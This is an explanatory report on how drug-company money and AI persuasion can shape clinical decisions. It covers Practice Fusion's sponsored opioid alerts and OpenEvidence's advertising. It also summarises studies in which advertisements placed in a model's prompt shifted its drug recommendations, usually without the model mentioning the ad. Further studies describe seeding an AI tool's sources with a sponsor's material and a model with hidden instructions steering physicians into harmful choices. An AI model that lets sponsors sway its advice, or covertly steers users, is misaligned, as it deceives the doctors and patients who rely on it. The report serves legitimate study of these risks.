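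The alert ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and fired about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016 it had reached 97,000 clinicians. At a meeting the following month, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids, and that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. That figure is weak evidence about the drugs themselves, because patients in the worst pain may have been more likely to get them. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued.

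Practice Fusion admits that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) goes further in its formal charges, where it alleges that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The department bases this estimate on the difference between the two groups, which may be partly due to the first group seeing more patients in pain. Even if the estimate is right, the alerts produced fewer than one extra prescription for every 2,000 times they fired. But software can repeat a message millions of times, so a message that rarely changes what a clinician prescribes can still do a great deal of harm.

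The charges also describe a poster about the project that the companies presented at a public symposium. The poster reported that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but it omitted what clinicians had prescribed and the fact that Purdue's marketing budget had paid for the alert. Anyone relying on the poster would have concluded that the software was making opioid treatment more cautious.

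In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. A little over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds, including the nearly $1 million that Purdue had paid it. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, some unrelated to opioids. They included claims that Practice Fusion had made similar deals over 13 other alerts and had obtained certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do. The civil claims remain allegations, except for the conduct Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case.

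Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case but required Practice Fusion to publish documents about the scheme and hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before clinicians saw it. That organisation later resigned. Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given it enough access to information and witnesses and had failed to replace it, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement, but in March 2022 it agreed to pay a $200,000 fine and extend the agreement by eleven weeks.

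### OpenEvidence: advertisements while the doctor waits

OpenEvidence also depends on drug companies' money, but it sells them advertisements instead of alerts. There is no public evidence that a sponsor has influenced its answers. MedCity News reported early in 2026 that the company's advertising revenue was running at more than $100 million a year. Its valuation had reached $15 billion by October, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026).

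The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told MedCity News that the system shows an advertisement during the few seconds it takes to gather evidence for a doctor's question, then removes it once the answer is ready. The company's privacy policy permits tailoring based on the topics doctors engage with and data from their devices. Michael Robinson, an investor in the company, claims that this gives drug companies "more precise targeting than other channels", because the advertisement reaches doctors just as they are looking something up.

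In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) says the systems that produce answers and those that display advertisements are "fully unconnected". It promises that advertisers will never be able to influence an answer, and says it marks advertisements clearly. Doctors can't inspect the systems to check these claims. The policy permits contextual advertising, which usually means matching an advertisement to what is on the screen, and "native" advertising, which usually means imitating the style of the surrounding content. The company can change the policy at any time by posting a new version.

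Under its terms of use, OpenEvidence (2025) may also collect data from users' prompts and sell it to licensed third parties, as long as the data can't be linked directly to any individual. A manufacturer that bought such data could learn which side effects doctors ask about most often and rewrite its advertisements to address them. This would tailor the message to a group of doctors instead of to one. The terms don't show whether any manufacturer has bought the data.

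Nadler told MedCity News that every clinical conversation improves OpenEvidence's understanding of how physicians reason through difficult questions, and that the company uses this to improve its tool's reasoning. Records of these conversations could also help a sender estimate a doctor's type, though nobody has shown that OpenEvidence uses them to influence prescribing.

A cardiologist who has just seen an advertisement for a heart failure drug may read a balanced answer about that drug more favourably, even if the answer itself contains no advertising. Ziegelstein (2026), in *Are Physicians Easy Prey?*, notes that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals not to sell advertisements meant to appear next to editorial content about the same product. Ziegelstein also describes a 2026 *JAMA* article on advertising in clinical decision support, which discusses tools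 that show advertisements alongside material that can count towards doctors' continuing education, and names OpenEvidence as a tool that uses advertising to offer free access. Ziegelstein urges doctors to avoid such tools, but was writing for EBSCO, which sells a competing product, DynaMed.

The free integration that Hughes reported in December 2026 could make targeting more precise. On a separate website, the tool can use only what the doctor types and does there. Software connected to a health record may also be able to use the patient's diagnoses and current drugs, the kind of information that triggered Practice Fusion's alerts. That information can also make an honest answer much more useful, because the doctor doesn't have to type in the patient's history. Hospitals that accept the offer need to know whether advertisements will appear inside the record, and whether anything in the record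 will help select them.

### What happens when a model reads the advertisement

If an advertisement reaches the model that writes the answer, it can change the model's recommendation. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that Mahmud Omar and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They tested 12 general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They gave each model the cases either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, and kept the patient's details and the treatment options the same.

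*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on a French medical AI site, describes a study of how advertisements affect the drugs that AI models recommend. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs, and the advertisement described a product without asking the model to recommend it. Across the study's 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time when they had seen the advertisement and 35% when they hadn't, a difference of 12.6 percentage points. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

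The effect of an advertisement in the prompt varied widely between developers' models. All three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 points, and OpenAI's models by between 3 and 18. Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect, so an advertisement doesn't always change a model's advice. Omar and colleagues tested versions available in February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

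The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations among acceptable treatments, and didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This limits the danger to patients but makes the influence hard to detect from a single answer. A patient may still pay more for the advertised drug, or get one that fits their circumstances slightly less well.

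Omar and colleagues also asked some models to explain their choice in their own words. Only 29.9% of these responses mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. A doctor could therefore mistake a manufacturer's arguments for the model's own assessment of the evidence. The models' stated confidence didn't change either, so a doctor couldn't use it to detect the advertisement's influence.

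The study tested models, not doctors, so it can't show whether a changed recommendation leads to a different prescription. Each conversation had one question and one advertisement, which was placed directly in the model's prompt. The advertisement wasn't adapted to the person asking, so the study didn't examine personalisation. A company that keeps advertisements separate from the model, as OpenEvidence says it does, would avoid this particular effect. No dedicated clinical product is known to have been tested in the same way.

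General-purpose chatbots may be more exposed to the problem, because doctors use them too and some now carry advertising. Southern (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, that OpenAI permitted some health advertisements and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. The model doesn't necessarily read the advertisements shown beside its answers. Advertising can also reach doctors through their patients. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advertising and large language models* that advertising in language models may affect which treatments patients choose, and a patient may arrive already wanting a particular drug.

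### Influencing the answer itself

A drug company can try to influence what an AI tool tells doctors without buying an advertisement, by changing the sources the tool uses. In *The invisible influencer*, an article for a medical communications agency, Everson (2026) advises drug companies to plan for this. The agency audits which sources AI tools cite when they answer questions about a client's drug. In one audit, it says, eight sources accounted for 55% of the citations of the client's brand. The client then knows where to place its evidence so the tools will find it. Everson calls this "influence planning".

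These are an agency's claims about a service it sells, and the article offers no evidence that the service changes what doctors prescribe. Companies have long tried to get their research noticed, and a tool gives better answers when it can find good trials more easily. But if a company fills those eight sources with favourable material, the answers could become one-sided. OpenEvidence's separation of answers from advertisements wouldn't prevent this, because the company wouldn't need access to the tool.

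Sponsors could also pay to appear in an AI system's answers. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which don't change the answer, from generative ones, in which the system writes its response using both the user's question and a sponsor's information. It suggests that a system might mention a sponsor's product where a generic one would do, or favour some sources of information over others for commercial reasons. In medicine, the tool might use a brand name as its example of a class of drugs, or cite a sponsor's trial first. A generative advertisement could also differ for every doctor, because the system writes it as it answers.

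No clinical tool is known to write sponsored answers of this kind, or to fit its arguments to a doctor's beliefs on a drug company's behalf. Most of what such a tool would need is already in use. Manufacturers buy prescribing records, advertising companies say they can send messages in response to a patient's record, and Practice Fusion let a sponsor help write its alerts. A seller would have a commercial reason to combine them only if a message written for one doctor worked better than one advertisement shown to all doctors.

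## Does personalising a message make it more persuasive?

To measure what personalisation adds, an experiment has to compare the same persuader, arguing for the same thing, with and without information about the recipient. Many well-known results come from experiments that didn't do this. If an AI system with a profile of the recipient beats a human who has none, the advantage could come from the AI or from the profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a study in which people gave more to charity after a personalised chat with an AI model than after a non-personalised chat about an unrelated topic. The change of topic might explain that difference.

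Personalisation has usually made messages little more persuasive in studies that made the right comparison. These studies tested members of the public, mostly on political or commercial topics, so the results apply only indirectly to clinicians.

### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The published total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once because they joined more than one experiment. In all, 42,357 different people took part.

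Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. They then chatted with a model that argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A chat with a non-personalised model moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

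Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising:

- They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant. This included age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and how much the issue mattered to them.
- They gave the same information to a second model, which picked the most persuasive of several draft replies.

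On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of what the conversation achieved without it. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, but it is small. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

Even the non-personalised models could learn about people during the conversation. If someone objected to the cost of a policy, the model could respond to that objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of giving the model information about the person in advance. That information might add more when a system sends a single message and gets no reply.

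*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819, in which GPT-4 argued against each participant's own view. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their traits and beliefs. A third group debated the model over six turns, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average.

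Argyle and colleagues predicted that the generic message would do worst, but they found no evidence that the customised message or the conversations did much better. Their experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so this result is compatible with the smaller gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

### Where the 81.2% figure comes from

The most quoted evidence that personalisation works comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. The odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

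The baseline for that figure is a debate between two humans, with no personal information on either side. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile. Writers often leave the baseline out. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for example, reports the 81.2% rise without it.

Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the human baseline, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. To isolate the effect of personal information, we can divide 1.812 by 1.219, which gives 1.487, or a rise of about 48.7% in GPT-4's odds. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In their September *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explained that this was a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a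 fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%.

Personalisation might have made GPT-4 slightly less persuasive or more than doubled its odds of success. The correction attributes this uncertainty to the small number of debates in each condition. Human debaters did slightly worse with personal information than without it, though that difference could also be due to chance. The study provides no firm evidence that personalisation has a large effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

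### Guessing what someone is like

Participants in these experiments supplied the information about themselves, but a commercial system often has to infer it. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis by Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), combines 41 studies of systems that infer people's personality from their online behaviour and then match messages to it. Online behaviour predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, and messages matched to personality had negligible effects on what people did. When Perla and colleagues adjusted for flaws in the studies' design, the effect of the whole process approached zero.

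Poor guesses about a person's traits would be enough to remove most of the benefit of personalising a message. If a system can predict 5% of the variation in a trait, its guesses have a correlation of about 0.22 with the true values. If the advantage of a well-matched message grows in proportion to how strongly someone has the trait, that system gets only about 22% of the gain it would get from perfect knowledge.

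Wrong guesses about the recipient can also do harm. Caffier and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, using short social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited someone very different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities.

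The first experiment found a penalty for false personalisation, and the second found a gain from personalisation. A study that compared only well-matched and badly matched messages would mix the two effects, and so could overstate the advantage of tailoring over a generic message. If a wrong guess reduces persuasion as much as a right one increases it, tailoring benefits the sender only when more than half the guesses are right.

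*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a different source of information, participants' heart rate and pupil size. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and talked to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions on everyday subjects, such as social media and the cost of living. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. Participants didn't know about this during the first two conversations.

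Before they knew, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, their opinions also shifted 0.57 points further towards its position, or about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is more than 20 times the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 1.07, or about 1 to 18 points out of 100.

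The design also doesn't show whether the measurements or the instructions caused the effect, because Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot both together. The instructions may have changed how it argued, whatever the measurements were. With both, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them, so it may have persuaded people by sounding more certain. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's measurements would help separate the two effects.

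### What happens in live advertising

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used advertisements on Meta's platforms in the UK to promote a single news article. The advertisements were aimed separately at women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55. One version was written for everyone. Three others were tailored to the group by adapting the tone, introducing themes associated with the group, or emphasising parts of the article likely to interest it.

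The last approach is closest to what the AI tool did with the two cardiologists, because it selects from facts already in the source. For an article about hiking, for instance, this approach might stress endurance for men and scenery for women. None of the three approaches significantly increased reactions such as likes, comments and shares, and some reduced them in particular groups.

Meta's testing tool gave each version a separate audience, but its software then chose which members of that audience saw the advertisement, so the study was not a true randomised experiment. A version could have got more reactions because it was more appealing or because the software showed it to more responsive people. Even when El Fraihi and colleagues didn't specify an audience, personalised wording shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%. Personalisation can therefore help a sender reach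 the right people even if it doesn't make the message more convincing to them.

### Facts and training add more

Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalisation with other ways of making a model more persuasive. The table shows how many points each method added, though the baselines differ somewhat.

| Change to the system | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26, not statistically significant |
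| Personalising | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Telling the model to supply facts made it more persuasive than seven other sets of instructions did, including a basic one that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the others depended on understanding the person. "Deep canvassing" draws out people's views before arguing with them, and "moral reframing" connects the argument to their values. Both were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions.

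Later work supports the idea that information is important to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system instructed to supply information moved people's views 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points more than people the researchers had selected through a four-round persuasion tournament.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores possible outputs, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model, one that anyone can download and retrain, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company with records of which answers led doctors to prescribe could use the same method without needing profiles of individual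 doctors.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also found that training matters. They had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. A small model trained on persuasive arguments shifted attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy material. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text. All the models personalised their texts, so the study can't show how much personalisation contributed, but it evidently wasn't enough to make GPT-4 persuasive here.

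### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared its scores with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this fell to 62% when the model was instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

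They also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personalisation. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system.

False claims don't seem to make a message more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become more persuasive. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. When a model has to produce many facts, it probably runs out of solid ones and includes doubtful ones.

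Newer models may be able to avoid this. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. The study tested only one model at one point in time, but it shows that a system can persuade people mainly with accurate information.

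Checking claims one at a time doesn't show whether a message is balanced. The answers the two cardiologists received would get a perfect score, because everything in them was true and fact-checking doesn't penalise leaving out a blood pressure figure. As models become more accurate, steering will depend more on which facts they include and omit, and these scores don't measure that.

### Why the results differ

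*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, and suggests that differences in researchers' definitions and methods may explain some of the conflict. The information researchers use to personalise messages ranges from age and gender to a person's written explanation of why they hold an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models such explanations and found only a small gain, although one would expect an explanation to be more useful than age and gender because it is about the decision itself.

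The benefit of personalisation also depends on how strong the generic message is. A long message can include several arguments, and each reader can respond to whichever one they find convincing. If the tool had given both cardiologists the arguments about hospital stays, home life and the single daily tablet, it might have persuaded both without any information about them. Caffier and colleagues limited posts to 280 characters, which leaves room for one or two arguments, so choosing the right one matters more. Personalisation should be most useful when space or attention is short, as when a doctor glances at a screen between patients.

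Studies also measure different outcomes. Experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues in 2024 are among the strongest evidence for personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues report that these four studies, with 1,788 participants, found personalised ChatGPT messages significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. Caffier and colleagues say the difference was in how persuasive people rated the messages, which isn't the same as a change in what they believe or do. El Fraihi and colleagues found that ratings could be misleading. When older adults judged which advertisement would appeal to people their age, they favoured the one style that significantly reduced engagement in the live test.

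Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found similarly mixed results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They combined seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI models and humans. Only one of their 12 comparisons involved personalisation, so the result doesn't show what personalisation adds.

The theoretical example, in which knowing clinicians' thresholds produced 12.5 extra treatments per 100 patients, is not directly comparable with an experimental gain of 0.43 points. The company in the example knew exactly what would tip each clinician's decision, which is much more than a model learns from someone's age, party or written opinion. The outcome in the example was also a yes-or-no treatment decision, while the political experiments measured opinions on a sliding scale. A small change in opinion can alter someone's decision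 only if they are already close to a threshold.

Most of these experiments also involved one message or one short conversation, and an advantage measured straight afterwards may not last. A month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, participants in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in their opinions. In one comparison, the conversation initially moved opinions by 8.8 points and a static message by about 6, but a month later the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points.

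Repeated contact could make personalisation more persuasive, because the system can learn from each response and try again, or less persuasive, if people start to recognise its approach. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines personalised models over time and describes an earlier long-term trial that varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its users. That trial measured users' wellbeing and how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether repeated tailoring changes decisions.

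### When a small average matters

A sender with many recipients can profit from a small effect. Suppose doctors' estimates of the chance that a drug will help are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each doctor prescribes when the estimate is above a threshold. Raising every estimate by 0.43 percentage points would move 0.43% of decisions across the threshold, adding 4,300 prescriptions per million decisions. This is only an illustration, since the 0.43 comes from political opinions and nobody has measured the equivalent for prescribing. But once a company has the data, an AI system can tailor messages at almost no extra cost, so even a gain this small could be worthwhile.

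The non-personalised conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points, which on the same assumptions would lead to 85,000 extra prescriptions. A rule that banned only personalisation would therefore leave most of the system's influence in place.

An average can also conceal a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved one person in 20 by 8.6 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would still be 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think people probably differ only modestly in how they respond to the same message, because tailoring relies on those differences and larger ones should have produced a larger gain. But a profile that omits the relevant characteristic can't reveal those differences. A doctor who once saw a patient collapse while taking a drug may respond to an argument that doesn't move other doctors, and demographic facts wouldn't help a system find that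 argument.

### What carries over to professionals

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying effect sizes from political experiments to health. Doctors make decisions that other people can check, and they have more training in judging evidence about drugs than most voters have in judging evidence about policy. A false claim that impresses a member of the public might make a cardiologist distrust the whole answer.

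Information may also have less effect on specialists. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know little about. A cardiologist who knows a heart failure trial well has less to learn from a list of its results. But clinicians often ask AI tools about fields other than their own, where they may be more like the participants in these experiments.

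Other differences would make doctors easier to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people outside a survey may not be willing to have long, demanding conversations about politics with a chatbot. Clinicians already ask AI tools detailed questions for their work. They also expect a medical reference tool to give answers full of facts, and that style was the most persuasive in the political experiments.

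A clinical tool might also have more useful information about its users. Prescribing records and past questions are more relevant to a clinical decision than the personality scores that Perla and colleagues examined. None of these experiments gave a model that kind of history or had it leave out different true facts for different experts. The nearest equivalent is a participant's written reasons for a political opinion, which made messages only slightly more persuasive. That makes a very large effect on doctors less likely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, especially when a tool gives a single short answer and can't gather information about the doctor during a conversation.

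## Can AI advice lead experts into decisions they would otherwise reject?

An AI model with secret instructions can lead physicians to make harmful decisions in their own field. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving one model two opposite instructions. Physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time when the model had to steer them towards harmful options, and 2% of the time when it had to steer them towards correct ones.

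Other researchers have tested AI that is wrong by accident, and in some of those experiments experienced doctors seemed to resist the errors well. Nearly all of this research varies the advice but not what the AI knows about the doctor, so it can show whether AI influences experts' decisions but not how tailoring changes that influence.

### An AI with hidden instructions

The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, and all had expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with help from a conversational AI model. Experts had agreed which options were correct and which were harmful.

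Every physician used the model under both instructions, without knowing that there were two. The experiment depended on this blinding because physicians who expected one version to mislead them would have checked all of its advice. Comparing each physician's results under the two instructions also rules out the possibility that more careful doctors happened to get the helpful version.

| Result | Model steers towards correct options | Model steers towards harmful options |
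|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions for which the model had a target. After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 43 to 51). More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

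Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. A doctor who spots a bad answer will usually take it for an ordinary mistake and may still trust the next one.

The 47-point gap probably overstates how far the hostile version moved physicians from their own judgement, because the other version steered them towards the right answer. If physicians working alone would have made a harmful decision 10% of the time, for example, the hostile version would have added 39 points and the helpful version would have removed 8. Barrit and colleagues' comparison doesn't show the true unaided figure. The 49% also applies only to decisions where the model had a harmful option to promote, about 11 per physician across the two versions.

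The physicians were also working on written cases. At a bedside they could have examined the patient, asked a colleague or seen a treatment start to fail, and they might have been more careful with someone's life at stake. They may have trusted the model because researchers provided it, but clinicians probably also trust software their hospital has chosen, so this may not make the result much less realistic.

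Members of the public respond to hidden aims in a similar way. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people asked an AI adviser about purchases or emotional problems. Advisers secretly aiming to promote a worse option shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

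The two experiments used different baselines, so the physicians' larger figure of 47 points doesn't mean that physicians are easier to mislead. Sabour and colleagues compared their hostile advisers with a neutral one, whereas the physician experiment used an adviser that pushed people towards the best option, which widens the gap. Both experiments still give little support to the idea that expertise makes people hard to steer.

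### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A doctor may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to AI explanations, uses a related term, *cognitive deference*, to describe a clinician giving an AI recommendation more weight than their own assessment. A family doctor who recognises few rare rashes should often defer to a tool that recognises most of them. Deference becomes a bias when the doctor follows bad advice as readily as good advice.

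Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians could choose to consult a language model. The control group got advice without errors, and the other group got advice that included wrong recommendations. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the other, and accuracy on the top diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. Both groups got AI advice, so the errors explain the difference, although AI-Rx presents it as the effect of using AI.

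Seeing how patients fare may not correct a doctor's trust in a tool either. In two experiments described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The doctors could see during the session which patients recovered, and the recoveries contradicted the classification. They still gave the treatment more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and judged it more effective for those patients. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, where the treatment had no effect on any patient.

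This is worrying because doctors rely on learning from cases. These doctors saw a series of results, and most didn't use them to overrule the software. A sender that convinced a doctor of one wrong idea about which patients respond to a drug might not have to repeat it.

### When experienced doctors resist wrong advice

The best evidence that doctors can resist AI errors comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each of skin disease and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. An AI model also gave a diagnosis, which was right about 79% of the time. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public judged whether a mole was cancerous.

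Each participant saw the AI's answer in one of four forms:

- the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it;
- the diagnosis with a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced it;
- the diagnosis with similar photographs;
- the diagnosis with a written explanation from a language model.

Written explanations had the largest effect on the public. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. For people who saw only the diagnosis and confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6 points, respectively. The public also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

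The doctors responded differently. AI advice raised the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was right by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. A written explanation helped them least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a diagnosis alone, though chance could explain that gap. The explanation did bring their confidence more closely in line with their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's interpretation that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people it can become part of the evidence.

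Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. In both groups, people with more expertise in skin disease were less likely to defer to it.

However, the doctors' accuracy could not fall much, because without AI their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. In most of the cases that the AI got wrong, a doctor would probably have been wrong anyway. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would have deferred completely without lowering their score. The study therefore shows that wrong advice did little extra damage on a very hard task, but it is much weaker evidence that doctors ignored the advice.

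### Seeing the advice first

Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first could cause *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. To look for this, Xu and colleagues counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was also right. Among doctors who read written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first.

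This result is uncertain. With 153 doctors divided among eight combinations of format and order, each combination had about 19 doctors, so 19 points is a difference of about four people. The definition of "deferential" is also loose, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses. A doctor who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would misdiagnose all of those cases about 70 to 80% of the time, and so could look deferential. Random assignment should spread such doctors evenly between the two orders, but it can't do so reliably in groups this small.

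The order also made no clear difference to final accuracy once everyone had seen the same information and had a chance to reconsider. The study has since appeared in *Nature Medicine*. In its abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, the team writes only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

The effect is still plausible, and an obvious remedy is to have doctors record their own view first, though some won't do it. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with 70 physicians that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Six physicians didn't follow the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answer, and all six were in the second-opinion group.

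When an AI tool is designed to persuade, whether doctors make a diagnosis before or after seeing its answer matters more than these small effects suggest. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the tool's answer, but one who asks the tool first, as people usually do with a reference service, has only the information selected for its answer.

### Doctors who adapt the advice

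Doctors can also accept part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied 228 US critical care physicians deciding how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose how much fluid to give over the next four hours and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. They had 14 to 16 treatment plans to choose from.

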